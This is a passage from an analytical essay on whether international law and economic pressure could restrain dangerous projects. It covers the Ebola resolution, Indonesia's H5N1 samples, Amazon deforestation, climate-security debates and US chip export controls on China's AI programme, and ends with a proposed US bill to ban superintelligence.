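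The part of the doctrine on force has fared worse. Libya remains the only case in which the Council has authorised force to protect civilians against the will of a functioning government. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026 without the Council's approval. Most governments still accept that sovereignty brings duties towards a state's own people, but they have not agreed that breaking those duties allows individual states to attack.

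The other resolution of 22 December recalls North Korea's responsibility to protect its population from crimes against humanity, a reference to abuses that a UN inquiry had found there. North Korea's nuclear weapons endanger far more foreigners than those abuses do, but the Security Council deals with the weapons separately, as a threat to the peace.

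## Ebola, virus samples and the Amazon: danger without a hostile act

The responsibility to protect concerns deliberate crimes. The builder in the desert means no harm, and neither does a government that has too few doctors or lets farmers clear a forest. Governments have argued over an Ebola epidemic, a collection of virus samples and the Amazon rainforest, and each time some people claimed that one country's neglect or ordinary policy concerned the whole world. None of these dangers was likely to end humanity, but they raise the same legal problem as the builder.

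### An epidemic as a threat to the peace

In 2014 Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, where it eventually killed more than 11,000 people. By September cases were doubling every three weeks. On 18 September the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2177, in which it determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. The American representative said that 130 countries had co-sponsored it, the most ever, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014).

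The Council used the language of Article 39 of the UN Charter, although no government had attacked anyone. It linked Ebola to security by warning that an uncontained outbreak could lead to civil disorder and a worse political climate. A cautious lawyer could therefore argue that the Council still needs some connection to conflict, not just deaths. But members would be unlikely to insist on that connection if a disease threatened to kill most of their own citizens.

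Resolution 2177 is a much weaker precedent for coercion. The Council did not mention Chapter VII, and it only encouraged the three governments to speed up diagnosis, isolation and treatment. Its sharper requests were for other countries to lift border restrictions and for airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the region. The presidents of the three countries had written to the United Nations on 29 August to ask for help, so sovereignty was not an obstacle.

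The Council was less united over Covid-19. The disease was spreading worldwide by March 2020, but the Council adopted its first resolution on it only on 1 July, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the World Health Organization (WHO). Even then, the Council asked mainly for a pause in armed conflicts.

### Indonesia's virus samples

Between July 2005 and December 2007, Indonesia reported 116 human cases of H5N1 bird flu, more than any other country, and 81 per cent of the patients died. These figures come from *What if states don't listen?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Scientists feared that the virus would begin to spread easily between people. They needed fresh samples from patients to detect such a change and prepare vaccines against it.

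For decades countries had sent flu viruses to a WHO network free of charge, and the network had passed them on to vaccine makers. Early in 2007 Indonesia stopped sending its H5N1 samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, complained that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without the country's permission, and that Indonesians would not be able to afford it. She claimed Indonesian sovereignty over the viruses and cited the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises each state's rights over its genetic resources.

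Critics replied that nobody should own a germ that could kill people everywhere. They also cited the WHO's health regulations, which require governments to report outbreaks but do not expressly mention samples. Supari's complaint about vaccines was well founded. When a different flu virus caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine.

Indonesia sent only a few samples while governments negotiated. In May 2011 the WHO's members settled the dispute by adopting the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed to share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that use the network agreed to pay about half its running costs. A vaccine maker that receives the viruses must also sign a contract with the WHO, in which it can choose, for example, to donate at least 10 per cent of the pandemic vaccine it produces and reserve another 10 per cent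 for sale at affordable prices.

Other states obtained a promise of samples without sanctions or threats, by addressing much of a reasonable complaint. But this took four years, and if H5N1 had begun to spread between people in 2008, scientists might have lost valuable weeks. Concessions could also be less likely to stop a superintelligence project, because a government that expects the system to make it rich and powerful will want far more than a share of vaccines.

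In May 2025, five years after the Covid-19 pandemic began, the WHO's members adopted a wider Pandemic Agreement. It promises a similar exchange of samples for vaccines but left the details to a later annex. Governments were unwilling to take orders from the WHO, and the agreement explicitly gives the WHO's staff no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

### The Amazon and an imagined ultimatum

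Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, took office in January 2019 and encouraged farming and mining in the Amazon. Clearing enough of the forest could push the rest past a tipping point, after which much of it would dry out and die, releasing its carbon. In *Who Will Save the Amazon (and How)?* (2019), Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar of international relations, imagined how other countries might react. In his scenario, a future American president gives Brazil one week to stop the destruction and threatens to blockade its ports and bomb critical infrastructure if it doesn't. China promises to veto any Security Council resolution authorising force, so the United States gathers a "coalition of concerned states". It also offers Brazil compensation, but only if Brazil stops the destruction first.

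Walt published the article on 5 August, about two weeks before fires in the Amazon became world news. According to Opinio Juris' *New Rule* (2019), he wrote that threatening Brazil with sanctions or force "might be feasible" because Brazil was not a true great power. He did not recommend such threats, and he repeated this when Brazilians protested. Brazil's embassy in Washington still called the article "an irresponsible exercise of arrogant rhetoric", according to The Globe Post.

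The fires soon led to a small test of economic pressure. Activists blamed Bolsonaro for letting farmers do as they liked, and he accused environmental groups of starting the fires to discredit him. He angrily rejected about $22 million in foreign aid but later accepted some of it, from Britain. France and Ireland threatened to block a trade agreement between the European Union and a South American bloc that includes Brazil. Bolsonaro then sent the army to fight the fires. Foreign Policy's *Do the Amazon Fires Point the Way for Future International Efforts* suggested that the threats had changed his behaviour and that economic threats might work for climate policy more widely.

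The longer record does not support that hope. Threats seem to have produced a visible gesture, but voters changed the policy by removing Bolsonaro. By the Brazilian space agency's estimates, the Amazon lost about 10,000 square kilometres of forest in the year to July 2019 and 13,000 two years later. The annual loss fell to about 6,300 by 2024, after his successor had revived enforcement.

### Eckersley's case for ecological intervention

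In *Ecological Intervention* (2007), the political theorist Robyn Eckersley had already asked whether states may use force in another country, without its consent, to prevent grave environmental damage there. She considered three kinds of case.

The strongest case for intervention is an emergency whose effects cross borders, such as a nuclear reactor about to melt down as Chernobyl's did in 1986. Eckersley argues that several states acting together could defend such an intervention as self-defence. The next strongest case is ecocide, the deliberate and systematic destruction of the environment, when it also involves serious human rights abuses. The notes to *Ecological Intervention* discuss Saddam Hussein's assault on the marshes of southern Iraq, where the population fell from about 250,000 in 1991 to around 20,000 in 2003. Eckersley thinks intervention in such cases has the same uncertain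 standing as humanitarian intervention. The hardest case is using soldiers to save other species, such as mountain gorillas. She finds moral support for this in environmental philosophy but accepts that it conflicts with states' established rights over their territory.

The builder in the desert most resembles the failing reactor, because the danger would cross borders and foreigners who acted would be protecting themselves. But engineers anywhere can interpret the signs of an overheating reactor. Nobody has seen a superintelligence fail, and the builder would dispute that anything was wrong.

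Mark Woods (2007), in *Some Worries about Ecological-Humanitarian Intervention and Ecological Defense*, objects that polluters rarely intend to hurt anyone, so force against them looks more like the preventive invasion of Iraq in 2003 than like ordinary self-defence. He also doubts that anyone can define ecocide well enough. An understanding attached to a 1976 treaty on environmental warfare treats damage as widespread if it covers several hundred square kilometres, and as long-lasting if it continues for about a season. Brazil has met both conditions every year for decades, yet nobody proposed bombing it. Woods adds that a war to save a forest might destroy it, because armies pollute heavily.

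A law student's note, *If You Can Bomb It, You Can Litigate It* (2021), argues that states could justify limited strikes over climate change as they have justified them over atrocities. It aims to win support for an international climate court and does not advocate war. But its precedents are weak. The note describes Kosovo as a United Nations intervention, whereas NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Security Council's authorisation.

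### The charge of colonialism

Eckersley anticipated that developing countries might see the armed protection of wildlife as "yet another imperialist scheme by the North". In *Ecological Intervention*, a short discussion of Eckersley's article, Lynn (2009) observes that many developing countries also regard environmental conditions on trade, a milder form of pressure, as a new colonialism.

Brazilians have particular reasons for this suspicion. Opinio Juris traces fears of a foreign takeover of the Amazon back to the 1940s. The military government of the 1960s promoted roads and settlement there under a slogan that meant "integrate to avoid conceding". A forged American textbook page showing the forest under American and United Nations control has circulated online since the early 2000s. Talk of force therefore helped Bolsonaro present deforestation as a defence of the nation. The same could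 happen with superintelligence. Engineers with doubts about a project might keep quiet once foreigners threatened to bomb it.

The charge also concerns unequal treatment. In *On Not Being Green about Ecological Intervention* (2007), Mathew Humphrey observes that European countries felled their own forests long ago, and that developing nations could fairly tell them to replant before intervening elsewhere. He also applies Eckersley's argument to the Maldives, which rising seas threaten with annihilation, mainly because of emissions from industrialised countries. If grave harm across borders justifies force, the Maldives would seem entitled to sabotage American or European power stations, a conclusion that almost nobody who favours coercing Brazil would accept.

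Destroying the forest is harmful even if the charge of colonialism is fair. People in poor countries would suffer most from a hotter climate, and Europe's past clearances do not reduce the carbon released by new ones. But the charge does affect who should pay to protect the forest. Norway had given Brazil more than $1 billion since 2008 for reducing deforestation, and it suspended the payments in August 2019 as clearing increased. Unlike an ultimatum, paying a country to keep its forest respects its claim to develop, but it works only if the government wants the money.

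Humphrey accepts that states might sometimes have to act against a catastrophic and immediate danger, but he opposes turning that exception into a general right because governments could use it as a pretext. He acknowledges the lawyer Ryan Goodman's contrary argument that leaders who claim a humanitarian purpose find it hard to abandon it later, which may make wars less likely to spread. The seven-month campaign in Libya counts against this argument.

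### The climate resolution that Russia vetoed

In December 2021 Ireland and Niger asked the Security Council to recognise a general link between climate change and conflict. Their draft resolution said that the effects of climate change could worsen the risk of conflict and pose a "key risk to global peace, security, and stability". If adopted, it would have been the Council's first resolution devoted to that link, according to Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021). The New Arab's *Russia vetoes UN resolution on climate change as global security threat* reports that the draft made modest practical demands, asking the Secretary-General to build climate risks into conflict prevention and to report back within two years.

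Twelve members voted for the draft on 13 December, Russia vetoed it, India voted against it, and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*. PBS's *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security* reports that 113 countries supported the text. Opponents said climate change belonged with broader bodies, such as the climate convention, which almost every state has joined, and that involving the Council would deepen divisions between countries. India argued that warming was chiefly a matter of economic development. Russia's ambassador warned that the resolution could give the Council a pretext to intervene in almost any country.

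A supporter of the draft replied, in the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2021), that the draft would merely let the Council use its existing tools to address climate change. Russia had offered its own text on instability in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, and it named the environment as one cause among others. Crisis Group suggests this text may have been a gesture to Niger or simply a distraction.

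Russia's fear of intervention was exaggerated, since the draft imposed no sanctions and Russia could have vetoed any later attempt to impose them. India's objection was stronger. Every country has a seat on the climate convention's bodies, but on the Council the five permanent members, several of them among the largest emitters, would judge everyone else and could veto any measure against themselves.

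The contrast between the Council's responses to Ebola and climate change weakens the hope that it will restrain AI. In 2014 members had to send doctors and keep borders open. Treating climate change as a security threat could eventually have pressed China, India and Russia to change how they produce energy, and none of them voted for it. The United States and China would have at least as much to lose from a finding that superintelligence threatens the peace.

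### Duties owed to every state

If the Council will not act, individual states may still have legal claims. In the Trail Smelter case, fumes injured one neighbouring state, which could then complain. But damage to the atmosphere, or a risk of extinction, affects every country, so perhaps no single state can show that it is specially injured.

The law deals with this through obligations that a state owes to the international community as a whole, which lawyers call *erga omnes* ("towards all"). The International Court of Justice recognised them in 1970 and gave the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery as examples. Under Article 48 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, when a state breaches such an obligation, any other state may demand that it stop, promise not to repeat the breach and make reparation to the victims. In 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar under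 the Genocide Convention over the treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. None of the victims was Gambian, but in 2022 the Court held that The Gambia could bring the case because every party to the convention has an interest in preventing genocide.

The Court applied this idea to the climate in an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. JusticeInfo's *The ICJ acts on climate change* (2025) quotes the opinion as calling climate change an "existential problem of planetary proportions". The judges held that customary law requires each state to use all means at its disposal to prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm to the climate system. According to the American Society of International Law, they found that each state owes this duty to all others, so any state may invoke another's responsibility for a breach. The duty is to take proper care, and ELAW's *Obligations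 of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) notes that a government can breach it by failing to regulate private companies.

The opinion also allows an injured state to bring a claim against each wrongdoer separately, even when many countries contributed to the damage, as A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis* explains. To obtain compensation, the state must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its loss. An uninjured state may demand an end to the breach and guarantees against repetition, but it cannot claim reparation for itself, according to Mondaq's *ICJ Issues Landmark Opinion on Climate Change*.

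Governments that oppose a superintelligence project could argue that it would be strange for states to owe everyone a duty to protect the climate but no duty to avoid causing human extinction. The state building the superintelligence could not defend itself by saying that a private company owned the data centers. But climate law draws on several treaties and decades of scientific assessments that governments approved, while experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would be dangerous. No court has yet applied such a duty to AI.

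Winning the argument would not by itself stop the builder, because an advisory opinion is not binding and the Court can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented to its jurisdiction in some form. Neither the United States nor China accepts that jurisdiction in general.

States that have not been injured themselves may cut trade if no legal obligation requires them to continue it, but their right to take countermeasures is less certain. In 2022 Western governments that Russia had not attacked froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and many lawyers regard that as a countermeasure on Ukraine's behalf. If they are right, a state that broke a duty owed to everyone might face similar measures. Such measures still could not include force, and the climate opinion gives no state a right to use it.

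### The plea of necessity

A government may also admit that it is breaking an obligation and plead that it had no choice. This plea of necessity does not require wrongdoing by the other state, so it is attractive against a builder that has broken no rule. Article 25 of the Commission's text sets strict conditions. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states owed the obligation or of the international community. A state cannot use the plea if it helped create the danger, and it may still have to compensate others for their losses.

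In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled on Hungary's decision to abandon a dam on the Danube that it had promised by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia. Hungary argued that the dam endangered the region's water and wildlife. The Court agreed that protecting nature could be an essential interest, but it found the danger too uncertain and thought Hungary had other ways to reduce it. It added that a distant peril can count as imminent once a state establishes that the peril is certain and inevitable. That helps people who think that waiting for a superintelligence to turn hostile would mean waiting too long. They would still have to prove that the danger is inevitable, though, and expert opinion on it ranges from likely to implausible.

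Necessity might therefore excuse a government for suspending a trade treaty or impounding equipment bound for the desert, if it had strong evidence. It could not excuse bombing, because Article 26 rules out the plea for breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules no state may depart from, and the ban on aggression is one of them. The Charter allows force in some cases, but necessity is not one of them.

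In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, and British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the oil before more of it reached the coast. No government protested, and the Commission later cited the episode as an example of necessity. But the ship was an abandoned wreck outside any other state's territory, and the oil was already coming ashore. In 1969 governments negotiated a treaty to let coastal states deal with such wrecks without having to plead necessity.

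### Whether reducing the risk requires limits on sovereignty

*What if states don't listen?* argues, as these episodes suggest, that many plans to reduce existential risk are unworkable without some restriction of sovereignty. It lists four reasons why a government may fail to reduce such a risk: it may not understand the problem, lack the means to act, lack an incentive, or refuse. According to the essay, effective altruists have worked on the first three and almost ignored refusal. Its proposals include a "Universal Declaration against Extinction" and a United Nations unit to investigate dangerous technology. The Secretary-General could also investigate a country's technology and recommend sanctions to the Security Council.

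Indonesia is one of the essay's main examples of defiance, but the 2011 settlement suggests that it fits the third category better, because Indonesia wanted a better bargain. The essay also says that the Council deemed Libya not sovereign in 2011, but Resolution 1973 reaffirmed its sovereignty while authorising force there. These errors make refusal look more common, and the precedents for overriding it look stronger, than they are.

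The essay considers the objection that powerful countries would enforce the limits only against poor ones. It replies that "selective justice is not worse than no justice" when the danger is existential, and adds that most of the danger may not lie in poor states. The first point is right in simple cases, since preventing one disaster is worth something even if others remain possible. But the second point undermines the first, because if the dangerous projects are in powerful countries, enforcement against poor ones removes little of the risk.

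Suppose two strong states and one weak state each run a project that might independently cause a catastrophe, and other countries can stop only the weak state's project. The probabilities are invented.

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe with no enforcement | Chance after stopping the weak state's project |
|---|---|---|
| Each project carries a 10% risk | 27.1% | 19.0% |
| Strong states' projects carry 10% each, the weak state's 1% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
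| Each carries 10%, but enforcement makes the strong states' projects riskier, at 15% each | 27.1% | 27.8% |

Selective enforcement helps a good deal in the first row and hardly at all in the second. In the third it does harm, for instance because the strong states stop sharing safety research or the dispute speeds up a race between them. The essay's reply assumes something like the first row, but the two leading AI countries are the strong states. Unfair enforcement could also lead countries that have done nothing dangerous yet to stop cooperating, as Indonesia stopped sending virus samples when it thought the system cheated it.

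The essay addresses whether powerful countries would obey the limits themselves by pointing to the World Trade Organization, where the United States has lost nearly half its cases and generally respected the rulings. That is fair evidence that great powers sometimes accept judgments against them. But the United States also blocked new appointments to the organization's appeals body, which became unable to work in December 2019. And losing a trade dispute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a technology that a government thinks will decide which country leads the world.

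The essay partly concedes the objection about mission creep, the tendency of a limited power to grow. It accepts that controls on biological research with both civilian and military uses could spread into much of the economy, but doubts that bans on biological weapons would. It notes that states already accept limits on profitable activities such as the arms trade. Nuclear inspections are better evidence that controls can stay limited, since inspectors have counted uranium and plutonium for more than half a century without taking over national energy policy. But the concession covers the hardest cases, including superintelligence. The chips and engineers that could produce it also serve hospitals and banks, so a ban would need a precise limit on what inspectors may examine.

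The essay's conclusion also covers both limits that governments accept and limits imposed on them. Governments give up some freedom whenever they join a treaty, and the flu framework, nuclear inspections and trade rulings all rest on that kind of consent, as would a United Nations unit that inspected laboratories by agreement. Imposing limits on a government that has refused them is much harder to justify, and the essay began with the problem of refusal. One reader commented that the barrier of sovereignty felt "pretty intractable" and called the essay's answers to that concern "sort of hand-wavy". The trade and flu examples offer little guidance on what to do about a state that refuses, because they involve states that agreed to be restrained.

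## Chip export controls on China: economic pressure on an AI programme

A government that refuses every limit on its AI programme may still depend on foreign companies for its chips. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to exploit that dependence and hold China back. This is the fullest test so far of economic pressure on a country's AI development. The United States acted for military and commercial advantage, not to protect humanity. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that America needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Four years later President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The results are still relevant to governments that want to stop a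 superintelligence, because they would have to exploit the same dependence.

### How a few companies control the supply

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, which specialised chips perform side by side. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, sells a chip called the H200 that can do about 10^15 (a thousand trillion) operations a second. In practice a chip might reach 40 per cent of that speed, because it spends time waiting for data from the others. For a training run of 10^26 operations, a scale that the largest American models had passed by 2025, the work comes to

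10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million days for a single chip. A developer with 30,000 H200s could finish in about 96 days. With chips a third as fast, it would need 90,000 of them or more than nine months. A country without the best chips can therefore still train such a model, but it pays more and waits longer.

Making these chips takes companies in several countries. Nvidia designs them and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet light machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American company produce nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. American and Japanese companies supply most of the other advanced tools.

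The United States also claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, so its export controls apply to TSMC. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted other chipmaking equipment. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes up for the lack of extreme ultraviolet machines by using older ASML machines and exposing each layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips.

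### The controls since 2022

| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences, which it normally refused, for the best AI chips and the tools to make them |
| October 2023 | Added the slower chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the first limits |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory and more machinery |
| April 2025 | Restricted the H20, a still weaker chip made for China |
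| August 2025 | Let Nvidia sell the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for the H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Required licences for some overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The largest retreat came in January 2026, when the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) put the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which stayed off limits. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could ship to China no more than half the number it sold to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff. The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets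 the greenlight* adds that Chinese buyers could not use them for military purposes. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had come to think that limited sales might slow China's push to make its own chips.

Beijing then held up the sales. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reported in May that Washington had cleared ten companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but that buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Chinese officials wanted them to buy Chinese chips, and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through American territory. RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) cites congressional records showing that the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced chips between December 2025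 and May 2026, though the approved chips were not necessarily delivered.

By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. They would fill twenty clusters of 30,000, each able to complete the training run described above in about three months. Some chips did get through, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of these and related chips to China for the quarter to 25 October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

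A Chinese company can also rent computing power abroad without importing chips. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A data centre may also need a licence if it starts using chips it already owns to serve such customers.

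Congress wants to go further. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026) and give Congress time to block certain licences. The Match Act would compel American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill in early December, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

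The Match Act would close a large gap in the export controls. China still buys ASML's older machines, and ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. So the United States and its allies have never cut off everything China needs, just as the Security Council never cut off North Korea's crude oil.

Under the Nicaragua judgment, a state may stop trading with another unless it has promised otherwise. China argues that the United States made such a promise by joining the World Trade Organization, and filed a complaint there in December 2022. The United States relies on an exception for essential security interests. Refusing to sell American chips is easier to defend than telling Dutch and Taiwanese companies whom they may supply, which also overrides the choices of friendly governments. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains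 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Chinese chips and smuggled ones

Huawei is China's main maker of AI chips. It shipped 572,000 in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who opposes tighter controls. He does not say where the figures come from, and they fit poorly with an official estimate. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

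Stockpiles might explain part of the difference. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor cores that reached Huawei through intermediaries. Each of Huawei's 910C chips contains two of these cores, so some of the company's recent output may have been made in Taiwan and packaged in China. Those stocks will run out.

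The number of chips is also a poor measure of their quality. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in April 2025 that a 910C did about a third as much arithmetic as a leading Blackwell chip. If all 572,000 Huawei chips were that good, they would equal about 190,000 Blackwells. Nvidia said it had shipped about six million Blackwell processors in the year to October 2025. Each chip contains two processors, so that is about 1.5 million chips every six months. On these rough figures, Huawei was supplying about an eighth of the computing power that Nvidia had supplied in half a year.

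Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its 384-chip system outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip one but uses about four times as much electricity, according to SemiAnalysis. The extra power use is less of a handicap in China, which has been adding power stations very quickly. Reliability has also been a problem. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and gone back to Nvidia's for training. But in January 2026 another Chinese company, Zhipu, said it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei hardware.

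Smugglers supply some of the rest. American investigators have been examining whether Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, diverted Nvidia chips to China. CNAS, an American research group, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips entered China illegally in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, which would be enough for four or five of the 30,000-chip clusters. The width of that range matters more than the middle estimate, because it means nobody knows how much computing power Chinese developers have.

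### The gap between the models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Stanford University's AI Index found an even smaller gap in which answers users preferred. The top American model led the top Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.7 per cent in February 2025.

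The lag is only seven months, but these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the controls. DeepSeek trained V3, the model that made it famous, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. A cluster lasts for years, so the first controls were slow to have an effect. Imitating a finished model also takes less computing power than inventing one, so a small gap in results may conceal a large gap in the capacity to make new advances. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models.

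Chinese developers themselves say that a shortage of chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In a technical report of December 2025, DeepSeek blamed its model's narrower knowledge on having used less computing power in training. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20 per cent. He said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, leaving little for research. A chip shortage is a convenient excuse for being behind, but the developers are also suggesting that the export controls work, which Beijing would not like them to say, and this makes their statements more credible.

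### Delay now, independence later

The controls gain time if they mainly slow China, but if they mainly speed up its self-sufficiency, they reduce the dependence that makes them effective. The former congressman writing in Townhall argues from experience that they speed up self-sufficiency. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business.

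The comparison has limits, because advanced lithography is much harder to reproduce than a satellite part. China also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund in 2014 and announced ambitious targets for domestic production in 2015. But the controls did change the behaviour of private companies that had been happy to buy from Nvidia and now had reason to help Huawei improve. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet made a working chip. The government reportedly hoped it would do so by 2028.

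China's response to the H200 is evidence against the hope that sales would keep it dependent on American chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise's view that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping. A government that turns away hundreds of thousands of good chips to protect its own manufacturers will pursue independence whether or not the United States sells to it. But China might have been less determined if the United States had never shown that it could cut off the supply.

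Both readings can be right at different times. Suppose that without controls China imports 100 units of computing power a year and makes 10 at first, and its own output grows by 20 per cent a year. With controls, it smuggles in 10 units a year and also makes 10 at first, but its output grows by 60 per cent a year. These figures are invented and ignore chips wearing out.

| Years after controls begin | Annual supply without controls | Annual supply with controls | Total so far without controls | Total so far with controls |
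|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 20 | 110 | 20 |
| 4 | 121 | 76 | 574 | 208 |
| 6 | 130 | 178 | 829 | 501 |
| 8 | 143 | 439 | 1,108 | 1,219 |

If a country could build a superintelligence in the fourth year, the controls would leave it with just over a third of the computing power it would otherwise have had. By the eighth year, it would have slightly more than it would have had without them, and other states could no longer cut off its chip supply. The case for controls therefore depends on when the danger arrives and what governments do with the delay.

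Better data could show how close China is to this pattern. The most useful figures would be the number of working advanced chips SMIC produces each year, excluding any made from TSMC's cores, and the gap between American models and Chinese models trained wholly on Chinese hardware. Rental prices for computing power would also help, since a shortage should make it more expensive in China than elsewhere. Researchers could test whether the controls caused the progress by comparing Chinese toolmakers' sales of restricted types of equipment with their sales of types that foreigners can still supply freely. If both grew equally fast after 2022, the controls probably made little difference.

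Some supporters of the controls argue that a longer American lead makes everyone safer, because companies that are well ahead have time to take precautions. That is true only if they use the lead in this way. Trump told the General Assembly that America was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there. Slowing one competitor does not reduce the risk of extinction if another is rushing to build the same system. Washington has also never offered to lift the controls if China limits its AI programme. The controls therefore fail the compliance condition drawn from North Korea, because China has no promise of relief to trust. They can restrict its supply of chips, but they are unlikely to persuade it to limit its programme.

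China can retaliate in ways that North Korea cannot. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that car makers and arms manufacturers need, and it tightened its own export controls on them in October 2025. The two governments then agreed to suspend some of their measures for a year. China again promised unspecified countermeasures after the American rule of November 2026. Still, the chip controls have one clear advantage over the embargo on Iraq, which is that they restrict a narrow class of equipment and nobody has shown that they have caused civilian deaths.

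### A bill to ban superintelligence everywhere

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, want to use export controls differently. On 23 September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department set safety rules. The department would monitor the most capable systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

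Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements, work with allies and adopt "policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. They name no other economic measure and do not mention force, whereas a draft international agreement treats sanctions as a step before force. According to Roll Call, the new department would have to work with the State Department to pursue the agreements. As the sponsors describe it, the bill sets a goal for American diplomacy and leaves later governments to decide how much pressure to apply.

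Its reach would depend on an unsettled definition. The sponsors' summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out actions that disempower humanity. But the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Under the summary's wording, the United States would oppose another country's system even if it only equalled human abilities, and many more projects would be in dispute.

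ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute in Washington, called the ban a profound mistake that would sacrifice medical and scientific progress. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry do not want a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. Their worry is reasonable, since China might continue without a pause. But the pause would also make an American request to China more credible, because the United States would be accepting the same limit.

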